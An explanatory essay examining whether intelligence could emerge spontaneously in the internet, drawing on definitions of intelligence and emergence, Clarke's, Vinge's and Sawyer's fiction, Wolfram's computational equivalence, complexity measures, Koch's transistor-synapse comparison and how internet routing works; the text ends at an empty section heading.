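# Can Intelligence Emerge Spontaneously in Large Complex Systems Such as the Internet?

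## What does the question ask, and where does it come from?

Engineers built the internet to carry data, and it now connects billions of devices. Since at least the 1960s, novelists, computer scientists and a few neuroscientists have suggested that such a network might become intelligent on its own, or "wake up", once it was large enough. The idea draws on the philosophy of mind and on complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Supporters usually argue that because many connected nerve cells in a brain can think, although no single cell can, many connected computers might be able to think too.

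The strength of that reasoning depends on what "intelligent" means, which system is supposed to become intelligent, and whether the conclusion is that this must happen, probably will, or only could.

### The terms

Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many different situations, including new ones. Legg and Hutter (2007) arrived at nearly this wording in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* by identifying the features that recur in other people's definitions. Their *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* adds that coping with one fixed, known environment is not enough; the range of situations must be one that "cannot be wholly anticipated". A rat that finds food in a maze, a sewer and then a strange kitchen has some intelligence. The internet's routing programs also reach a goal when they send data around a broken cable, but only in one narrow kind of situation that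 their designers foresaw. Intelligence comes in degrees on this definition, so anyone who predicts that a network will "become intelligent" needs to specify a threshold. Most writers on the subject mean human level or above.

A system is conscious if being that system feels like something. The taste of coffee is one such feeling, and dreamless anaesthesia is a state without any.

Complexity means having many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to describe or predict, as in a national economy. A box of spare parts is not complex in this sense, however full the box, because the parts do not act on one another. The formal measures differ. Some count components and links, while others take the length of the shortest full description, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders: random noise has a very long shortest description and no organisation at all. "More complex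 than a brain" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the measure. (The neuroscientist Christof Koch's well-known comparison of the internet with the brain rests on a count of components.)

Emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack on their own. A tank of water has pressure, for example, though a single molecule does not. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) acknowledge that there is no agreed definition, but they require more than surprise. There must be a new, shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does without tracking individual molecules. AI researchers often use the word more loosely. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), their most common definition is any ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack.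 Krakauer and his co-authors also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as the use of a few general ideas to solve a broad range of problems, so a network could gain surprising new capabilities without being intelligent.

"Spontaneous" means without anyone designing or training the system as a whole to be intelligent. A clear example of a spontaneous property is that quartz produces a voltage under pressure, which Krakauer and colleagues say "was never a target of design, learning, or selection". Human intelligence is spontaneous in a looser sense, because natural selection shaped it but nobody intended it. An AI model that a company trains to solve problems is not spontaneous, even if its abilities surprise the company. The words "as a whole" matter because people designed every router and program on the internet, but nobody designed them to form a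 mind together.

### Why consciousness is a separate question

Intelligence concerns what a system does, while consciousness concerns what, if anything, it experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this distinction in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He argues that people confuse the two because they find both in themselves and project human qualities onto things that superficially resemble humans. People do this with chatbots because chatbots use language. As far as Seth knows, nobody has claimed that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, is conscious, although its underlying design is rather similar to a chatbot's.

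Present AI systems seem to be intelligent without being conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes rapid gains in language, vision, memory and attention, alongside broad agreement among scientists that current systems are not conscious. Some disagree, and Seth mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who thinks conscious machines already exist. Those who think current systems are not conscious disagree about why. Computational functionalists hold that the right kind of computation produces consciousness, so a network of computers could in principle be conscious. Biological naturalists hold that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious, which rules out machines of any size built from computer chips.

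A biological naturalist can consistently expect those same machines to become extremely intelligent. So proving that the internet can never be conscious would not settle whether it can become intelligent. Nor would proving that it is already conscious, since a newborn baby presumably feels a good deal but can do very little.

Much of the writing on whether the internet could wake up does not separate intelligence from consciousness. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) begins with Skynet, the defence network that becomes "self-aware" in the *Terminator* films. It then discusses Koch's suggestion that it might already "feel like something" to be the internet, and a novel in which the Web becomes the smartest entity on the planet. BBC Science Focus' *Could the internet become conscious* gives the popular form of the argument, that with enough connections consciousness may naturally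 start to form. These are mostly claims about experience, and they bear on intelligence only where the reasoning behind them would apply to both.

### From Clarke's telephones to Sawyer's Web

Accounts of the idea usually start with Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein". SF Encyclopedia's *Playboy* entry dates it to that magazine's January 1964 issue, though other accounts give 1961 or 1965. In Sullivan's (1997) summary, posted to a mailing list as *Re: Singularity*, the world's telephone system, together with its switches, computers, electronic libraries and tracking systems, reaches "criticality" and with it "a weird sort of consciousness". On 1 December 1975, every telephone in the world starts to ring. The journalist John Markoff, quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, describes the network as behaving like a newborn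 baby and causing chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

The word "criticality" comes from nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction only above a critical mass. Applying the word to a telephone network assumes that minds also have a critical size, and the story gives no separate reason to believe this. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book on accelerating technology, rejects the assumption. It says the telephone network will never wake when it hits "some critical density", though AI programs running on very fast machines might.

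Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has credited the story as an inspiration. The idea that a self-aware system could arise from billions of interconnected computers goes back at least to Clarke, according to Markoff's *The Coming Superbrain* (2009).

The idea entered technological forecasting through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He gave a paper in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, and a revised version reached a wider public that winter. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed several ways in which technology might create a greater-than-human intelligence:

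- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks "and their associated users", which may "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

He expected one of them to succeed within about thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast covers all the routes together, so it doesn't show how likely he thought the network route was.

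The four words about users change the proposal, though readers easily pass over them. In the abstract of *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), another version of the essay, they are in brackets. Vinge treated networks as a form of "intelligence amplification", in which machines extend human minds, and he contrasted this with building an AI. He described the internet as a "combination human/machine tool" and counted its users, millions of intelligent agents, among its working parts. He thought intelligence amplification would be easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. That argument doesn't apply to a network of machines on their own. Vinge came closer to Clarke when he wrote that, with networking widespread enough, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened", though he didn't say that they would actually awaken.

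Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Wake* (2009) again leaves people out. Its mind, Webmind, arises by accident on the World Wide Web. *Webmind Says Hello*, a fictional letter from the character published in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how. Data crosses the internet in small packets, each carrying a counter that falls at every step so that lost packets eventually expire. In the novel, billions of mutant packets have counters that never reach zero. Groups of them come to behave as cellular automata, arrays of cells that change state by simple rules, and a mind emerges from their patterns.

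Webmind calls itself "a consciousness" and warns in the same letter that it will be hard to outwit, so here too experience and ability come together. As evidence of its mind, it offers a document that scores very high on a measure of the complexity of information. But even in the novel, complexity doesn't explain all of Webmind's abilities. A teenage girl teaches the new intelligence to read and leads it from website to website, and its abilities grow with the lessons.

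The idea has since reached academic philosophy, where Nick Bostrom gives it a passage in his book on superintelligence.

### Which system is supposed to wake?

Clarke, Vinge and Sawyer described different things. *Weaving the Web*, Berners-Lee's book about his invention, divides the Web's infrastructure into four layers: the transmission medium, the computer hardware, the software and the content. If we also include the users, we can distinguish three candidates for what might become intelligent.

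People who count devices, transistors or connections are considering the machines and cables alone as the candidate for intelligence. This is the least promising candidate, because a general-purpose computer with no program pursues no goal, and connecting a billion of them does not give them one.

If the candidate is the internet with its software running, it includes everything that acts on the network without direct human control, from routing and search to automated trading and, increasingly, AI models. Berners-Lee touched on the difference that running software makes in a 1995 speech, which Elon University has archived. He said that neurons seem to work as an integrated team, and people do so in parts, whereas Web documents "just sit there". He expected the documents to start moving about and interacting soon, and he asked whether his listeners would bet much money on their making sense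 as a whole. Some of the software today is AI that companies have deliberately trained to be capable, so finding an intelligent program on the internet doesn't show that the internet itself has become intelligent.

Vinge's candidate was the whole network together with its human users. This system already contains billions of intelligent parts, so it is even easier to mistake their intelligence for the whole's. The claim is informative only if the whole can reach goals, in new situations, that its members could not reach separately. Treating people and their links as one entity is not absurd. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that if everything is physical, there is no principled reason to deny that a country, spread out but exchanging information internally, is a single thing that might have psychological states. His conclusion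 is about consciousness, but someone asking about intelligence can also count people and their connections as one system. Berners-Lee (1999), in *Weaving the Web*, found the analogy of a global brain "tempting" and noted that a brain's intelligence emerges on a level of which no neuron could be aware. If the analogy holds, users could be part of an intelligent whole without being able to notice it.

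### Certain, likely or merely possible

Suppose C stands for "this system has reached a stated level of complexity" and I for "it becomes intelligent spontaneously within a stated period". Claims about networks becoming intelligent imply different values for P(I | C), the probability of I given C.

- The sufficiency claim: any system that is complex enough will become intelligent, whatever its other features. P(I | C) is near 1.
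- The likelihood claim: a system that is complex enough will probably become intelligent. P(I | C) is above one half.
- The possibility claim: a complex system has some chance of becoming intelligent. P(I | C) is above 0.

A number near 1 is also above one half, and a number above one half is also above 0, so whoever proves sufficiency gets likelihood and possibility for free. Nothing comes free in the other direction. The brain is the case people reach for, and some invented figures show how little it proves. Say that intelligence needs complexity plus a further feature F, which might be a long history of natural selection. One complex system in a thousand has F. Of those that have it, 90 per cent become intelligent, and of those without it none do. Then

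P(I | C) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0009.

Brains exist in this imaginary world, which proves that a complex system can become intelligent. The likelihood claim is still false, and the probability would have to be more than 500 times as large to make it true. The existence of brains also doesn't show that the internet has any chance of becoming intelligent, because its chance in this world is zero if it lacks F.

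Evidence against the claims also affects them unequally. A single system that is complex enough but stays unintelligent seriously weakens the sufficiency claim, which covers every sufficiently complex system. The likelihood claim is compatible with a fair number of such failures. No finite number of them refutes the possibility claim, but this is also a weakness, because a claim compatible with any observation predicts very little.

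The scientists whom Slate interviewed were more cautious than the headline. Koch said that the internet could be conscious "in principle". The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that it could be the physical basis of a planetary mind, but called consciousness there "unlikely in the extreme". The physicist Sean Carroll also saw no barrier in computing capacity, but did not think the outcome "at all likely". Sawyer came closest to the sufficiency claim, speaking of an inevitable "tipping point" as the Web grows more complex. All of them were discussing consciousness, but the reason Dennett and Carroll gave for their doubt also applies to intelligence. Evolution organised the connections in brains over millions of generations, and they knew of no comparable process at work on the internet.

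Others decline to give odds. In Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?*, published in the mid-2010s, an astrobiologist asked whether something akin to strong AI, meaning AI with human-like abilities, could emerge from the devices, algorithms and human minds online, and answered, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else." This uncertainty is easy to mistake for support. People who don't know whether something can happen will usually refuse to put its probability at exactly zero, and so will agree that it is possible. But that probability reflects what they know, and the network's real chance might be considerable or nil. Deciding which requires either a process by which intelligence could arise or a defensible estimate of the chance that it would.

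## Is complexity enough for intelligence?

If the sufficiency claim is true, enough complexity will always produce intelligence, so nobody needs to identify a process or estimate a probability. The futurist Zoltan Istvan gave the popular version in a column for VICE, writing that "most any system that grows in complexity" will eventually reach an organised and possibly self-aware consciousness, and that for the internet the only question is when. He set no deadline, so the prediction can't be proved wrong by waiting. His evidence is that the human mind evolved from reactions between amino acids, but this is a single case and supports only the possibility claim. Istvan also thought the most likely route was for aliens to beam a program to Earth, in which case the internet's intelligence would not have emerged spontaneously.

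Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argues much more carefully for a conclusion that is, if anything, stronger. He claims that the kind of sophisticated computation people associate with intelligence is already almost everywhere.

### Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence

The argument starts from Wolfram's broad definition of computation in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), which includes any process that follows definite rules, whatever the process is made of. The laws of physics determine how a cloud responds to heat from the ground, much as a program determines what a computer does with its input. By this definition, brains, weather and computers all compute, so they can be compared on one scale.

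Some systems on that scale are universal, which means that with the right starting state they can carry out any computation that any computer can. Universal systems can be very simple, though engineers used to assume they had to be elaborate. Wolfram studied systems in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram reports that at least four of them, rule 110 and three others like it, are universal.

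Wolfram generalises from this that no process in nature can carry out a more sophisticated computation than a universal system can. The bolder part of his principle is that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple reaches this limit. By "obviously simple" he means behaviour that only repeats or nests. The principle covers what systems do from ordinary starting states as well as what they could do from specially chosen ones.

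If intelligence is the ability to do sophisticated computation, it should not take billions of years of evolution to produce. Wolfram writes in *Intelligence in the Universe*, a section of the same book, that we should then see it "all over the place". People who say that the weather has a mind of its own would then be nearly right.

The principle is a conjecture, and Wolfram accepted in *The Validity of the Principle* that it was far from obvious to most people with traditional scientific training. It is also hard to test. Proving that a rule is universal requires a way to set up the starting state and decode the result so that the rule imitates a system already known to be universal. Wolfram sees almost no limit on how complicated the setup and decoding might have to be. The critic Foundalis calls the principle "void of content" in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*.

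Even if it is true, it tells us very little about the internet, because every ordinary computer is already universal, apart from having limited memory. Universality guarantees that some starting state would make the system run an intelligent program, if such a program exists, but not that the system will ever be in that state. A new laptop can run any chess program, but it can't play chess until somebody installs one. Wolfram acknowledges that the starting states that arise in nature might all lead to very simple computations, and that the proof for rule 110 used extremely complicated starting states to do rather simple computations.

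Wolfram answers that a single pattern can contain many computations. Rule 30, another of the 256, produces an irregular pattern from one black cell, and he strongly suspects that essentially every possible computation occurs somewhere in it, though finding a particular one may be impractical. If he is right, the pattern contains intelligent programs too. But a computation inside such a pattern gets no information from outside and has no effect there, so it cannot reach a goal in the world. Someone would have to find it, decode it and connect it to something outside, which would require knowing what to look for.

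Equivalence in this sense also ignores speed. Two universal systems can carry out the same computation even if one takes a second and the other a billion years, but only the faster one would be useful for avoiding a falling rock. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem takes, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied it to some of Wolfram's questions in *Book Review* (2002).

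Wolfram's deeper reply is that the word "intelligence" has no general meaning. He finds learning, adaptation and abstraction, which seem to be signs of intelligence, in systems that nobody would call intelligent. A stream carves a channel that records its past flow and affects where it flows later. A fluid moving round an obstacle adapts in the sense that it minimises the energy it loses. He guesses that any workable definition will depend on details of human intelligence.

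Intelligence is defined here as reaching goals across many different situations, including new ones. This definition doesn't mention humans, and it separates the stream from the rat. Water that collects in a hollow stays there, even if climbing a few centimetres would let it flow on to the sea, whereas a hungry rat climbs out. We can call the sea the water's "goal" only while the way there is downhill. Wolfram might answer that this just picks out a kind of behaviour that humans care about. That may be so, but it is also the kind of behaviour people have in mind when they ask whether the internet could become intelligent.

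Wolfram later came close to conceding the point. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016), he still saw no clear line between the intelligent and the "merely computational", but he said that a box that thinks as well as any brain would have no goals of its own, because human goals come from a particular biological and cultural history. He finds useful programs by running perhaps a trillion simple ones and looking for any that do something worthwhile. This method, which he also describes in Edge's *Mining the Computational Universe*, depends on someone who already has a purpose and can recognise a program that serves it.

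On Wolfram's broad reading, then, the internet is already intelligent, but so is a thunderstorm.

### What do complexity scores measure?

The claim that complexity is enough for intelligence might be more plausible under a different measure of complexity. The three formal measures that matter most here all apply to a description of the system written as a string of bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has a very low K because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because few sequences have a program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^c of the strings of n bits can have a program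 that short. With c = 20, fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

Static on an untuned radio has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a recording of a conversation of the same length, so high complexity by this measure cannot by itself be a sign of intelligence.

How complex something looks is also a poor guide to its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Wolfram* (2003), a set of notes from one of Wolfram's talks, lists several standard compression methods that fail on complex cellular-automaton patterns. Yet the pattern from rule 30 has a tiny K, because the rule, the starting row and the number of steps are enough to rebuild all of it. No program can calculate K for every string, so nobody could calculate the internet's K exactly, even with a complete description of it.

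The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth to deal with the problem of noise. The depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program, or one almost as short, takes to print it. A sequence of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program just copies it out, and a string of a million zeros is shallow too. A string is deep if it has a short description that takes a very long time to unfold, so depth is a sign of a long history of computation. Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. If intelligent systems are deep, they should need a long time to form, so a network would not suddenly become intelligent when its last few connections were made.

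Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd developed, is the length of the shortest description of a system's regularities. Random noise scores close to zero because it has no regularities to describe. But someone has to decide which features count as regularities, so two careful people can give the same system different scores.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
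|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| A million coin flips | Close to the maximum | Very low | Very low |
| The first million digits of pi | Very low | Higher than either of the above | Low |
| The genome of a bacterium | Fairly high | Probably high | High |

The second and third measures fit our intuitions better, since they rank a genome above static. But a high score on either is still not sufficient for intelligence. A country's tax code has many regularities, and so a high effective complexity, but it pursues no goals. The complete record of a long weather simulation can be deep without being intelligent. A brain a minute after death has almost the same wiring as when it was alive, so any measure of its wiring gives nearly the same score, but it can no longer reach any goal.

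### Brains, earthquakes and quantum dots

A defender of the claim could answer that a system's activity matters more than its wiring, but several physical systems make that answer difficult to defend too. In *Complexity Synchronization in Emergent Intelligence*, Mahmoodi, Kerick and colleagues (2023) calculate a complexity index from the timing of sudden changes in a system. The waits between changes follow a power law, in which the frequency of a wait of length τ is proportional to τ^−μ, and μ is the index. In a healthy brain μ is about 2, so a ten-second wait is about a hundredth as common as a one-second wait. When events happen at random at a steady average rate, the frequency of long waits falls much faster with their length.

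Earthquakes, solar flares, liquid crystals and blinking quantum dots (tiny crystals that emit light in flickers) all have an index close to the brain's, yet Mahmoodi and colleagues remark that they are clearly not intelligent. The brain surely differs from an earthquake on many other statistics, but if this kind of complexity were sufficient for intelligence, solar flares would be intelligent too.

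In their account, the flare lacks mutual adaptation, meaning that its parts do not change their behaviour in response to one another. They illustrated this with a simulation of two groups of simple agents moving on a flat surface. An agent in the first group lost a point for every member of the second group it saw and gained a point if it saw none. The second group had the opposite incentives. Each agent compared its last two payoffs and became more likely to repeat whatever had just gone better. The first group learned to flee and the second learned to chase. The average payoff for the whole system peaked at about 0.2, compared with roughly zero when the agents did not interact.

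Mahmoodi and colleagues suggest that the correlation between the two groups' complexity indices measures the intelligence of the whole system. One simulated game of chase is limited evidence for this claim. The best group size also depends on which version of the measure they use. The correlation for whom the agents relied on was above 0.95 with ten agents per side and fell as the groups grew, while the correlation for whether they fled or followed peaked at thirty. In any case, the simulation does not show that complexity alone is enough for intelligence, because the programmers gave every agent a learning rule at the start.

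Someone could still say that earthquakes and tax codes, or the ecosystems that the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raises as a counterexample, are not complex enough or not complex in the right way. To show that they are not complex enough, one would need a measure of complexity and a threshold, and no supporter of the claim quoted so far has given either. If "the right way" just means the way in which intelligent things are complex, the claim that complexity is enough for intelligence becomes true by definition. If it means something more specific, such as mutual adaptation, then intelligence requires that feature and complexity alone is not enough.

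### How rare are intelligent programs?

The counterexamples show that complexity doesn't guarantee intelligence, but they don't show how common intelligence is among complex systems. A counting argument suggests that it is extremely rare.

A device that receives n bits and answers yes or no has 2^n possible inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions it could compute. For n = 3 that gives 256, which is why Wolfram had 256 rules. For n = 10 it gives 2^1024, or about 10^308, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The chance of picking a particular 10-bit function at random is therefore about 10^-308.

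The same reasoning applies to programs. Suppose a particular behaviour takes 1,000 bits to specify, about as many as in 125 letters of ordinary text. A program generated by coin flips then has a chance of about 2^-1000, or 10^-301, of producing it. Ten billion devices that each tried a trillion random programs a second for ten billion years would make about 3 × 10^39 attempts. Their chance of a single success would be about 3 × 10^-262.

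The obvious reply is that very many different programs might count as intelligent, since rats, crows and people are all intelligent to some degree and behave quite differently. If M of the 2^1000 possible 1000-bit programs are intelligent, the chance of picking one at random is M/2^1000, and M could be enormous.

This reply is correct, but it helps less than one might expect because part of M is duplication. If we add 9,000 bits that are never read to a 1,000-bit program, we get 2^9000 versions of it. But there are 2^10,000 programs of the new length, so the fraction is still 2^-1000. Only programs that are intelligent in different ways improve the odds.

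Even a very generous standard can leave the odds poor. Suppose a task has a right answer, yes or no, for each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, and any function that gets at least 60 per cent of them right is accepted, which is a very low bar for intelligence. About 10^298 of the 10^308 functions pass, so accepting them all, as the reply suggests, raises the chance of success by a factor of 10^298 over accepting only the perfect one. But picking a function at random is equivalent to flipping 1,024 coins, and the chance of getting at least 60 per cent heads is less than one in ten billion.

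The example is also a counterexample to the claim that complexity is enough for intelligence, at least if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity. Writing out a function of ten bits in full takes 1,024 bits, and by the earlier count almost none of these functions has a much shorter description. Nearly all of them are therefore about as complex as they could be, yet do about as well on the task as random guessing.

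The argument can't be used to estimate how likely intelligence is to emerge on the internet, because it treats every function or program as equally likely, and in real systems they aren't. A random function's outputs for different inputs are unrelated, whereas most physical processes and most software respond to similar inputs in similar ways, which is often a good strategy. People also write the internet's software for particular purposes. The argument doesn't apply to selection and learning, because they build on partial successes instead of starting again with each attempt.

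No one knows how long the shortest intelligent program is, either. It may be short. A program that tries every possible program in turn and keeps the best one so far would fit on a page, and with unlimited time it could do well at a huge range of tasks, but on a real computer it would get through very few of them. So the fraction of programs that would be intelligent with unlimited time might be much larger than the fraction that would be intelligent on a real computer, and no one has measured either fraction.

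### Does "emergence" explain anything?

People who expect the internet to become intelligent often say that intelligence would simply emerge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, criticised this use of the word in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*. He argued that the usual definition of emergence, high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. In his view, calling something emergent therefore hardly narrows down what it is and doesn't explain it.

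His main complaint is that learning that intelligence is "emergent" doesn't change what anyone expects a mind to do. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence conveys any less. He doesn't object to the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics gives the details.

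The pseudonymous author DragonGod answered in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* that calling a property "emergent" does rule something out, because it means that none of the parts has the property to any degree. "Consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" therefore predicts that no single neuron is even slightly conscious, and a conscious neuron would refute it. DragonGod compares this to calling a sorting algorithm "recursive", which doesn't specify how to write it but does narrow the search. A commenter objected that weighing more than a kilogram would then be an emergent property of a brain, since no neuron weighs that much, and that nobody uses the word that way. Another quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 complaint that everyone who defends the word gives it a different meaning.

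A more recent reply, *Emergence Spirals* (2025), defines emergence differently again, as a cycle in which steady pressure disturbs a stable system, the system settles into a new balance, and that balance becomes the base for something new. Efficient road networks are emergent on this account, but the heat and noise of traffic are not. Slime moulds looking for food also grow efficient networks, much like Tokyo's railway. *Emergence Spirals* agrees that the word doesn't explain what a thing is, but argues that it places the thing in a familiar pattern, so that we can understand intelligence by analogy with evolution, for example.

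In the discussion under that essay, *Is Emergence Magic?*, one critic objected that giving a new concept an old name does not answer the original criticism. That seems right to me for the argument about the internet, but the defenders are also right that "emergent" excludes two other explanations, that one of the parts was already intelligent or that somebody designed the whole to be intelligent. This makes it a useful label for the kind of event that Clarke and Sawyer imagined. But the label cannot raise P(I | C), because it applies equally well to a network that becomes intelligent and to one that only develops traffic jams.

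Physics has examples of what a better theory would look like. Gupta and Jayannavar (2021), in *Emergence in Science*, describe the Vicsek model of flocking, in which each simulated bird takes the average direction of its neighbours plus a random error. With small errors the whole flock flies the same way, and above a critical level of error the order disappears. They also describe the Kuramoto model, a population of oscillators such as flashing fireflies, each with its own natural rhythm. The phase θᵢ of oscillator i, meaning how far it is through its cycle, changes at the rate

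ωᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is its natural frequency, N is the number of oscillators and ε is the strength of the pull between them. When ε is small the fireflies flash at different times. Past a critical value, some of them lock together, and as ε grows further nearly all of them do. The critical value depends on how widely the natural frequencies vary.

Both are cases of emergence, and each has a named variable with a testable threshold. In the Kuramoto model, that variable is coupling strength, not size. The model divides the pull each firefly exerts on another by the number of fireflies, N, so a weakly coupled population stays out of step however many fireflies join it.

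Some people think that no such model could ever explain certain properties. Gupta and Jayannavar call this strong emergence, in which the theory of the parts usually cannot explain the features of the whole. They also quote the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to reconstruct the universe from them. If Anderson is right, failing to derive a mind from the specifications of routers and cables doesn't prove that no mind will appear, but people who say one is bound to appear haven't derived it either.

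## Is the internet built like a brain?

Most people who expect the internet to become conscious give no figures, but Christof Koch did a calculation. He included it in his 2012 book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, and Slate repeated it in an article that quoted him on the question.

### Koch's count

Koch estimated that the internet had about 10^18 transistors by multiplying several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each. The human brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions that pass signals between nerve cells, so by this count the internet had about a thousand times as many transistors as the brain has synapses.

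His estimate soon grew. In a 2013 interview with Wired, part of which downes.ca reposted, he spoke of 10 billion computers with a couple of billion transistors each, or at least 10^19 in total. That is about the number of synapses in 10,000 people, as he wrote the following January in Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Universal?*

Round figures for the mid-2020s give a still larger total. Suppose people use five billion phones and personal computers, and the main processor in each has ten billion transistors. That makes 5 × 10^19 transistors, or 50,000 for every synapse in one brain. Ten million AI data-centre processors with 200 billion transistors each would add only 4 per cent. Each memory cell also contains a transistor, and a phone with 8 gigabytes of working memory and 128 gigabytes of storage has about 400 billion cells. If every device had that many, counting them would raise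 the total to about 2 × 10^21.

But a transistor in a processor is a switch that behaves the same way throughout its life, whereas a synapse passes signals on with a strength that changes with use. Brains store much of what they learn through these changes. To imitate a synapse, a computer has to store its strength as a number, which might take eight memory cells, and then multiply by it, which takes a circuit of perhaps a few thousand transistors. But that circuit can do a billion multiplications a second, while a typical synapse passes on only a few signals a second, so one circuit can do the work of a great many synapses. No single number of transistors is therefore equivalent to a synapse. Even at 10,000 transistors per synapse, though, the internet would have the equivalent of more synapses than a brain, so a shortage of hardware is probably not what prevents it from thinking.

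The internet is far ahead of the brain by some measures, but far behind if we count connections. A brain has 10^15 synapses, or links between cells, and 86 billion nerve cells, so each cell has more than 10,000 synapses on average. A phone usually has one or two links, to a mobile mast and a wireless router. Five billion devices with two links each have 10^10 links, a hundred-thousandth of the number of synapses in a single brain.

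Counting nerve cells can mislead even within one brain, as Koch himself pointed out in a paper with Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells. Yet people who lose nearly all of it do not complain of any loss of consciousness, though they walk unsteadily and slur their speech (Tononi and Koch, 2014, *Consciousness*). What the cells are connected to and what the connections do must matter more than how many cells there are.

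### How data crosses the internet

When somebody emails a three-megabyte photograph, the sending computer cuts it into about 2,000 packets and puts the destination's address at the front of each one. The packets pass from router to router. Each router has a routing table, which lists blocks of addresses and the neighbouring router for each block. The router looks up the packet's address in the table and sends the packet to the neighbour listed. If two entries fit the address, it uses the more specific one. The sender resends any missing packets, and the receiving computer puts the photograph back together.

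The internet consists of more than 70,000 networks, run separately by telephone companies, universities, firms such as Google and others. Their routers exchange routes using a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol. Suppose a university, U, buys its connection from company A. A's routers announce to networks B and C that they can reach U's addresses. B and C add their own names to the route and announce it to network D, which now has two possible routes, B–A–U and C–A–U. D's routers rank the routes first by the network operator's policy, which often favours the neighbour that is cheaper to use, and then by length. They reject any route that already contains D, because packets sent that way would travel in a loop.

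If the cable between C and A breaks, C withdraws its route and D's routers switch to the one through B without anyone having to intervene.

Computers also adjust the speed at which they send packets. In the classic form of congestion control, a sender starts with a small number of packets in transit and adds one more for each round trip. When a packet goes missing, which usually means that a router is overloaded, the sender halves the number. With 40 packets in transit and a round trip of a tenth of a second, it sends 400 packets a second. After a loss this falls to 200, and it takes 20 round trips, or two seconds, to get back to 400. Millions of computers following such rules can share the same cables reasonably well without central control. This sharing is a case of emergence, because no single sender could produce it alone.

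### What adapts and what doesn't

Routing comes close to being a learning rule, a rule by which a system changes its own connections in response to what happens to it. Routers update their tables of routes when cables break. But an ordinary router handles its thousandth broken cable exactly as it handled the first, because its table records which routes exist now, and the rules for filling in the table stay the same until an engineer changes them.

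Brains also change in response to success. When an action leads to a reward, chemicals such as dopamine help strengthen synapses that were active shortly beforehand, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat the action. Routers have no comparable mechanism. They forward a packet from a mathematical proof in the same way as a packet from an advertisement, and no later signal strengthens the connections that carried the proof.

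A failure in February 2008 shows how little internet routing depends on whether data reaches its destination. Pakistan's government had ordered internet providers to block YouTube, so Pakistan Telecom announced a route for some of YouTube's addresses that led nowhere. The route was meant only for Pakistan, but the company's international provider spread it abroad. Because it was more specific than YouTube's own route, routers around the world used it, and many people could not reach YouTube for about two hours. The routers correctly followed their rules, but those rules did not take account of whether videos were arriving, and engineers had to repair the routes themselves.

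The network as a whole has no goal either. Each operator sets its policies for its own reasons, often to save money, so packets regularly take a longer path than they need to. Weird Things' *the amazing, conscious internet?*, a sceptical blog post from 2011, describes the internet as a system that moves data and records how much went where, without training or learning, and leaves everything else to its users, though it accepts that future algorithms might optimise the routes. Some operators now use machine learning to manage traffic, but they choose the target, such as shorter delays, and even perfect routing would only make the network better at delivering packets.

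This argument is weaker if the internet includes the software running on it. Recommendation systems and advertising auctions learn from what people click, so they do strengthen whatever has led to success. But companies designed and trained these systems for their own purposes. A click that improves one shop's recommendations doesn't change how the shop's computers connect to the rest of the internet, so the learning stays inside separate programs.

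### Sejnowski's case for likeness

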